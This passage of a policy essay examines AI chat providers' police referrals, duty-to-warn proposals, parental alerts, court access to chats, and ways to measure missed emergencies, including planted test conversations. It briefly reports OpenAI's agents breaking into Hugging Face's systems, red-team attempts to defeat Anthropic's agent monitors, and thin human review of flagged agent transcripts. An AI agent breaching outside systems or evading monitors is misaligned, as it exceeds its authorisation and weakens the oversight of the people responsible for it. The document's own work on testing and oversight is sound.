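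Two such movements can differ in who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it moves. Under the theory, a change in any of these needs a new justification. Cheon and colleagues divide a referral into the original conversation, automated detection, human review, the report to the police, and later use by prosecutors. Each step changes at least one of these features, so a good reason to let a reviewer read a threat doesn't automatically justify giving it to a prosecutor.

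They start from the premise that a provider should use a conversation only to answer the user, which they acknowledge is a moral choice and not a finding about what users expect. For exceptions, they compare three sets of US rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the emergency clause of the Stored Communications Act, the federal health privacy rules, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three apply only to serious harm and require a judgement based on facts or good faith, but only California's rules require an identifiable victim.

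They drew up eight criteria from these rules and some additions of their own. In October 2026 they checked 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI against the criteria that apply to companies. The table splits the last criterion in two. "Presumed" conditions must hold unless the company has published a narrow exception.

| Condition for a referral | Strength | What the six companies' documents contain |
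|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Harm about to happen | Presumed | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| An identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumed | No company requires it |
| A person decides, from facts in the chat, using published factors | Required | Only OpenAI describes human review before a referral; none publishes the factors |
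| Police for risks to others, not for self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI makes this distinction |
| No more information than necessary | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| Separate control over using the chat to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Users can learn the criteria and procedure in advance | Required | Only OpenAI describes both |
| Users learn of the referral afterwards | Recommended | No company promises it |

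OpenAI does best if its April 2026 safety notice governs, because that notice limits referrals to physical danger. Its later privacy policy still allows disclosure to protect rights and property, and if that policy governs instead, no company limits referrals to physical danger. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding one sentence saying which document applies.

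Three researchers made the judgements separately and agreed on 41 of 48, so the documents were mostly clear enough to classify. The researchers could not check what the companies do in practice. The position on self-harm also rests on an OpenAI statement from August 2025.

Cheon and colleagues would normally require a threat to be imminent before it is reported, but they allow an exception because a strict rule would miss someone who is buying weapons but hasn't chosen a date. The exception requires concrete evidence of means and preparation, and a person must judge that the user intends to attack and realistically could. It might have covered Tumbler Ridge, depending on what was in the chats. For concerns that don't meet this standard, the paper recommends warnings, account restrictions and directions to counselling.

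Taken literally, though, the test rules out every referral by all six companies. A referral that lacks a required condition "cannot be justified", and none of the companies meets the requirement to publish the deciding factors. By that reasoning, Anthropic should not have warned the sheriff's office. But the vagueness of Anthropic's policy did not make the deputies any safer. It makes more sense to treat publication as something a company owes all its users, and to judge each referral by the danger and the evidence.

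The proposal for prosecutors is more persuasive. Cheon and colleagues want a judge to decide separately whether the state may punish someone for the conversation itself. US law already has a similar rule for certain addiction treatment records, which prosecutors can't use against a patient without a court order or the patient's consent. The police could then act quickly on a threat without every angry message leading to a felony case.

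### A duty to warn

All these referrals were voluntary. Some lawyers want to require providers to act, by analogy with *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case. A patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Cheon and colleagues cite Lior's 2026 proposal to give AI companies a narrow version of this duty, applied case by case.

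The argument for a duty to warn is strong when only the provider knows about a threat. An ex-wife who is warned can stay with her sister, change the locks or ask a court for protection. A duty would also lead the provider to treat threats to strangers more like threats to its own staff, which it has every reason to report anyway.

In *Tarasoff* the therapist told the campus police, who briefly held the man and let him go, but nobody warned the woman. OpenAI's April notice likewise describes telling the police, parents and a contact the user has chosen, but not the person under threat. The provider often won't know who that person is, and in Palm Beach it took the police to find her.

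The analogy to a therapist's duty to warn has weaknesses. A therapist knows the patient, can ask what he meant, and is trained to judge the answer, while a reviewer sees text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. The therapist's duty is also an exception to a legal promise of confidentiality, and AI companies have made no such professional promise to their users. A duty to warn alone would require companies to disclose some conversations without requiring them to keep the rest confidential.

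It would probably also lead companies to report too much, since they could be sued for not reporting but rarely for reporting. In the invented screening example, 1,069 dangerous people and about 12,000 harmless ones reach reviewers each week. Suppose the reviewers can confidently clear 90% of the harmless ones, and the provider refers everyone else to the police to be safe. The police would get about 2,270 names a week, more than half of them harmless people. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Grossman and others that found poor-quality reports and overloaded police under the existing duty to report child abuse material.

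A mistaken report can do serious damage. Armed officers who expect a bomber may meet a frightened man who doesn't know why they have come. Marks warned in 2019 that automated suicide detection on social media could lead people in a mental health crisis into confrontations with the police and unnecessary hospital stays against their will. This is a good reason not to report self-harm to the police unless no ambulance or crisis team can reach the person.

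Users may also stop confiding in AI assistants. Research that Cheon and colleagues cite found that people read fewer privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance, and that fear of coercive treatment leads some patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. Neither finding concerns chatbots. But if a man no longer tells the assistant about his ex-wife, the assistant can't talk him out of anything and the provider has nothing to flag. The effect may be small so far because most people don't know the rules, as DuckDuckGo's survey found, but a safety policy shouldn't depend on users misunderstanding how the system works.

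The effect of the duty depends on what triggers it. If it arises only when an employee has read a threat, a company can avoid it by reading less, and the sealed systems now being tested with business customers would make that easy. If the law also requires companies to look for threats, they would have to screen everyone. A duty that begins once a trained reviewer has found a serious threat to an identifiable person seems the better option, as long as something other than fear of liability keeps the company looking.

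In October 2026 US federal law permitted such warnings but didn't require them, and it required companies to report only child sexual abuse material. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. It doesn't require operators to tell the police or a relative. The Tumbler Ridge suits may show whether existing law imposes a wider duty on a company whose staff have read the chats.

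### Telling a parent or a friend

For self-harm, a relative or friend is usually a better person to tell than the police, and OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is based on this idea. Parents whose accounts are linked to their teenagers' now get alerts on more subjects, which Webull, an investment site, listed in August 2026 as violence, self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities, and explicit sexual or graphic content. Constantin reports that OpenAI is also working on an alert for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

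The more topics that trigger an alert, the more often one will reach a parent who makes things worse. If a boy writes about hurting himself because his father beats him, an alert could anger the father and warn him that his son has disclosed the abuse. An alert about sexual content could reveal to hostile parents that their daughter is gay, putting her in danger when she had been safe. Leaving the transcript out of the alert helps only a little, since a parent can demand to see the child's phone.

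Reviewers could reduce this risk by checking whether the teenager has described the parent as the danger and sending those cases to a child protection service or a crisis line instead. To check, they would have to read more of the conversation. This is hard when the only evidence is in an older chat, such as one in which the boy explained a bruise.

When a user might be violent towards others, notifying a family member can sometimes be a middle option between doing nothing and calling the police. It might suit a teenager who keeps asking about school shootings but has made no plan. It suits the man outside the office much less well, because he is unlikely to have nominated a contact, and a friend who rings to ask what is wrong may only make him more careful.

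### Chats in court

A court can order a provider to disclose conversations that raise no safety concern. TechSpot reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and the real number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. In one case, a teenager sued social media companies over addiction and mental health problems, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about what his father meant by a remark about the settlement money. The teenager's lawyers later settled with three companies and dropped the case against the fourth. One of his lawyers said the messages had not affected the outcome.

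The police often don't have to ask the provider for conversations, because they find them on the user's phone. Zero data retention doesn't protect those copies.

Courts can also order a provider to keep chats beyond its published retention period. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright suit. The order covered chats deleted by ordinary users with no part in the dispute, but not those of Enterprise customers or customers with zero retention. The order did not improve oversight, since OpenAI held the material separately for legal purposes. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

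In 2025 Altman argued that conversations with an AI should be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer. This legal protection, called privilege, lets a person keep certain confidential communications out of court. Chatbot conversations generally don't have it.

A privilege covering her chats could help the woman with the missing bank card. If she leaves her partner and they fight over custody of a child, his lawyer might demand the chats and use her account of sleepless nights to argue that she is unstable. With the privilege, she could refuse to hand them over but still submit the message about the card as evidence of how he treated her.

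But the man threatening his ex-wife could refuse too, and she might need his chats to persuade a judge that he is dangerous. A sensible privilege would need an exception for threats of serious violence, similar to those in the rules for therapists. It would also have to specify whether the provider may still make referrals, because a privilege that only keeps chats out of court would not stop an employee from sending them to the police.

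## Testing whether harm to one person gets noticed

A provider that reviews only flagged conversations can't count the emergencies it missed. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations in a month and confirm that 900 involve real danger, the provider knows that 90% of its flags were right, but not whether the month contained 1,000 dangerous conversations or 100,000.

Comparing one detector with another doesn't reveal cases that both miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after answering, stating whether it involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The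 78% would stay the same if both overlooked the woman's message about her bank card, which they may well do, since she hasn't asked for anything harmful.

The method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so reviewers could have read every flag from those methods without learning of it.

The overlap between two detectors' findings gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose one finds 100 real cases and the other finds 80, with 60 in common. The second detector found 60% of the first one's cases. If it finds 60% of all cases, there are about 133 in total (80 ÷ 0.6). Together the two found 120, so about 13 went undetected. This works only if the cases one detector misses are no harder for the other to find. Similar models tend to miss the same vague messages, so the number missed could be far higher.

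People who read only flagged material can't fill this gap, even when no user's privacy is at stake. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week from the AI agents that do its own research and engineering, and that staff read about 50 of those transcripts.

### Planting test conversations

A provider can find out what it misses by planting test cases. A tester opens an ordinary account and poses as a person in danger, over several weeks if necessary. A small group keeps a sealed record of each test and how staff should respond to it. The reviewers don't know which cases are tests, and the group steps in before anyone contacts the police or a relative.

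The table shows invented results for 200 planted cases of each kind.

| Planted case | Flagged | Read by a person | Right action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message stating an emergency | 190 | 180 | 171 |
| A delusion that grows over six hours | 110 | 90 | 54 |
| Three messages over two months | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Two accounts planning one attack | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A provider that planted only the first kind of case could report that it handled 86% correctly, but the figure across all four kinds is 29%. In the growing-delusion cases, the software misses 90 and the reviewers misjudge 36 of the 90 they do read, so better software would solve only part of the problem.

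Planted cases don't reduce users' privacy, because no real user wrote them. They also add little to reviewers' work. In the invented screening example, about 13,000 cases a week reach reviewers, so 800 planted cases spread over three months would add at most 0.5%. The method also works where staff can't read the text, since a tester can pose as a business customer with zero data retention (ZDR) and check whether the right alert arrives.

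Testers can plant only the dangers they have thought of, and they may write the test conversations too neatly. Real users make jokes, change the subject and leave out the important part. People who have worked in women's shelters or on crisis lines would probably write better cases than engineers, and much better ones than a model whose style the classifier may recognise. Reviewers also need a firm rule to treat every case as real, or one of them may dismiss a suicidal user as a test.

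The provider should also plant harmless cases, such as a man giving away his dog because his new flat doesn't allow pets. These show how often staff misjudge innocent people, but not what share of all flags are wrong, because that also depends on how rare real danger is.

Outsiders have already tested monitors of AI agents in a similar way. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitors for its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

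In August 2026 OpenAI added its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18 to its existing ones on mental health. These measure how the model behaves, so a model could pass all of them by giving a suicidal teenager a kind and sensible answer, even if nobody at the company noticed the teenager.

### Reading a random sample

Staff could instead read the records of randomly chosen users, flagged or not. This can reveal dangers that no tester thought of, but it provides very little information about rare ones.

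Suppose reviewers read the records of 10,000 random users and find nobody in danger. If a share p of all users is in danger, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n for large samples. For 10,000 users, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, which would be 300,000 people among 1 billion users.

| Users read, no case found | 95% upper bound | People in danger this allows among 1 billion | Reviewer-years at ten minutes per user |
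|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 250 |

To show that fewer than one user in a million is in danger, staff would have to read the private conversations of 3 million people and find none of them in danger. A provider might be able to afford this, but it is hard to see how it could justify the reading to those people.

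The table's figures also depend on reviewers recognising every case they read. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles, so finding no cases in 10,000 records would be consistent with as many as 600,000 people in danger. A reviewer may be able to spot a stated emergency in ten minutes, but could hardly connect mentions of a bank card, a broken wrist and a question about shelters across two years of conversations.

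Random reading works better for common harms. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 15 people in a sample of 10,000 would show signs of suicidal planning. If the software had flagged 12 of them, the provider could estimate from real users that the software catches between 52% and 96% of such people.

A provider can learn more from each conversation it reviews by sampling those that score just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose 1 million conversations a week fall in that range, and reviewers read 2,000 of them and find 40 real cases. That suggests the threshold misses about 20,000 cases a week in that range. Reviewers will also have read 1,960 conversations without any benefit to the people who wrote them. They still won't find cases that scored close to zero, as Adam Raine's last photograph did, according to his parents' complaint.

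### Donated conversations and reports from outside

Some people would willingly share their conversations with researchers. A woman who has left a violent partner, for example, might let them check whether anything she typed was flagged. She could also tell them things no reviewer could know from the chat, such as that she sent a message about a bank card a week after her partner first hit her.

Her consent makes this much less intrusive than random reading, though she can't consent for her sister or her partner, whose secrets may be in the same conversations. The larger problem is that some people who were harmed won't donate, such as a woman whose partner still reads her phone, or someone who never realised that the assistant was reinforcing a delusion. Donated conversations can therefore show that a system misses a certain kind of case, but not how often.

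When users, families or the police report a harm, staff can do a similar check by tracing the case through the logs to find where the response failed. In the two best-known cases, it failed at different points. According to the Raines, the software flagged Adam's messages but no rule sent them to a person. In Tumbler Ridge, staff read the chats but didn't tell the police.

Staff can trace a case only while the records exist. A family may take months to discover that a son had been talking to a chatbot, and a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days will by then have nothing to examine. The provider could keep a short record of each flag and decision for longer. But if the software never flagged the son's conversations, there would be no record of them, and staff couldn't tell whether it had missed a warning sign or there had been none to catch.

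Tracing also means opening a named account, so it should go through break-glass review, with the same safeguards against invented reports.

A provider could publish the share of confirmed outside reports that its own systems had already flagged. If families and police report 50 confirmed cases in a year and the provider had flagged 20 of them beforehand, it missed 60% of the reported cases. This figure over-represents deaths and arrests, because people seldom report less visible harms.

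### What the public can count

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how little outsiders can learn without the providers' data. It reports finding no public source with complete data on how many US conversations involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or on how many of those ended with the assistant encouraging the user or failing to discourage them.

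They first searched databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news reports. After removing duplicates and general warnings from one database, they had one individual case left for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then built an estimate from indirect evidence. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to all the main chatbots and multiplied it by the estimated number of US users. They based the share of bad answers on OpenAI's tests of successive models, which suggested about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year.

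| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad answer | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Individual cases left in the news database | 1 | 3 |

The estimates are probably too high. OpenAI's tests used deliberately challenging conversations, on which a model should do worse than on ordinary ones. The 0.15% is also a single estimate from October 2025, but the calculation applies it to two years and to companies that have published nothing comparable. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium and trust the trend (more bad answers in total, but fewer per conversation) more than the totals.

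Even if the estimate for 2025 were 100 times too high, there would still be 40,000 bad answers, compared with three cases in the database. Most bad answers presumably don't lead to a death or a lawsuit, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of what the database misses. But it supports the conclusion of Mengesha and colleagues that some harms are too private for anyone to report, and that outsiders need the providers' data to study them.

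The law requires companies to report little of this data. Under the EU's AI Act, they must report certain serious incidents to the authorities, who don't have to publish the reports. California's rules for the largest developers, like those that New York will introduce in 2027, cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so they would not cover one user's suicide.

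### Measures worth publishing

A provider could publish four measures without revealing anything about a user.

| Measure | How to count it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases caught | Share that reached a person and led to the right action, for each kind of harm | Testers plant only easy cases |
| Speed | Time from the first worrying message to review, and from review to action | The clock starts at the flag, or missed cases drop out |
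| Wrongful flags | People whose chats staff read for no good reason, and bans, alerts or referrals that proved mistaken | The provider counts only successful appeals |
| Unjustified staff access | Share of audited views without an adequate reason, and the number of users affected | Auditors accept any reason in the log |

Providers should publish all four together, because it is easy to improve one by making another worse. For example, a provider could catch every planted case by flagging everyone, or avoid wrongful flags by flagging nobody.

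Averages can hide the worst delays. If staff review 95 urgent cases within an hour and five after four days, the average is just under six hours, even though no case took close to six hours. A better report would give the typical time and the time for the slowest 5%. It would also separate the wait for staff review from the time taken to pass a report on, since hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait but wouldn't speed up a report that takes days to get from the FBI to a local police station.

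Auditors can also plant records to measure unjustified access. They could create an account in a famous singer's name, fill it with dull conversations and make sure nothing in it is flagged. Any employee who opens the account will have to explain why.

OpenAI's count of police referrals doesn't show how many cases the company should have referred. Counts of flags and banned accounts have the same weakness, since a rise could mean more danger, better detection or more mistakes.

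### What outside assessors examine

Readers have little reason to trust such figures if the provider both sets and grades the test. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies, which is known as embedded assessment. METR did the first, spending three weeks at Anthropic. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

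Longer arrangements followed in the autumn.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, incidents and the company's management of risk |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Alignment and safeguards, partly by trying to defeat them |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training |
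| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitors |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

OpenAI's assessors do not appear to read user conversations. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists transcripts from training and evaluation runs among the material its staff may read over six weeks, and does not mention users' chats. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that has four months, but its questions also concern the models.

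The position at Anthropic is less clear. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data. METR may therefore come across some customer data, but that is very different from checking whether staff notice a customer in danger. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's work includes testing model safeguards. That could extend to the classifiers that screen users, but the announcement doesn't mention the people who review what the classifiers flag.

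Charnock and colleagues focus on AI that companies use internally because its risks are serious and can appear without warning, which is a defensible choice. They want assessors to check whether monitors cover the important activity, whether they flag harmful behaviour reliably, and whether staff handle the flags properly. Assessors could check the same three things in a system that screens users. Charnock and colleagues also recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would suit the four measures.

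If companies extended the first arrangements to users, they could redact important evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the report. A company would have a weaker case for hiding how many planted emergencies its staff missed, since that number would hardly help a competitor build a better model.

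Access to employees could matter more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But a reviewer who thinks a backlog is hiding emergencies may not want to raise that concern through their employer.

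OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a weakness that criminals could exploit, as long as it has an end date.

An assessor could do much of this work without reading any real conversations. It could write the planted cases, keep the sealed record, time the responses and compare the access log with reviewers' stated reasons. Only disputes over wrongful flags would require someone to read what a user wrote, and the assessor could ask that user first.

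### Whether providers have a duty to know

A test helps only if the provider wants to know the result. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that companies owe long-term users of an assistant duties like those a trustee owes a beneficiary, because the company controls how the assistant behaves, users can't check what it does, and the product encourages them to rely on it. One of these is a duty of care, which for Lange includes learning enough to see when someone should act. A company that could detect a growing harm but doesn't look has failed in this duty, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm.

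Lange sees a possible loophole in which a company could choose a design that lets nobody detect the harm, then cite users' privacy. Lange argues that a company may limit what it sees to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning what it has a duty to know. Because this distinction depends on the company's reasons, Lange wants companies to document their reasons and independent reviewers to check them.

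A company's reasons for sealing chats are hard to check, and it can have more than one. It may sincerely want to protect its users and also have noticed that the Tumbler Ridge families are suing over conversations that OpenAI's staff had read. Planted cases offer a more practical test. Before a provider seals its consumer chats, it could run the same cases through the old and new designs and publish both results. If the share caught fell from 60% to 20%, and an affordable change that exposed no more text would raise it to 40%, the provider would have to explain why it hadn't made that change.

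Lange's duty is also narrow. It concerns harms such as delusions and emotional dependence, which build up gradually in one user's conversations. Lange recommends monitoring for these harms by looking for patterns in data from many users, which would probably miss one frightened woman. The company also owes the duty to its users, so the argument gives little protection to an ex-wife who has never used the assistant.

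The strongest reply is that a provider should not watch everyone in order to help a few. In the invented screening example, software examined 1.2 billion people to look for 1,200. Nearly all of them gave up some privacy for someone else's safety, without being asked. We don't expect a phone company to listen to every call for threats, although some calls certainly contain them. The software could also be used for other purposes. A program that finds women who are afraid of their partners could, with a few changed words, find women seeking an abortion, and a government could order the provider to make that change.

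Lange concedes part of this, accepting that a duty to know also gives the company power over users, because it has to observe them more closely to meet that duty. Lange limits the duty to what is reasonable and does not resolve its conflict with privacy and encryption.

The reply seems right about random reading, which exposes thousands of people and would probably miss the woman anyway. It is also a good argument against storing every conversation for years in case one becomes useful. It is weaker against software that checks a message on arrival and only prompts the assistant to offer help, since no person learns anything, though a government could still use that software for something else. It doesn't apply to planted conversations, because nobody is being watched, and a provider that decides to look at less can still use them to measure what it misses.
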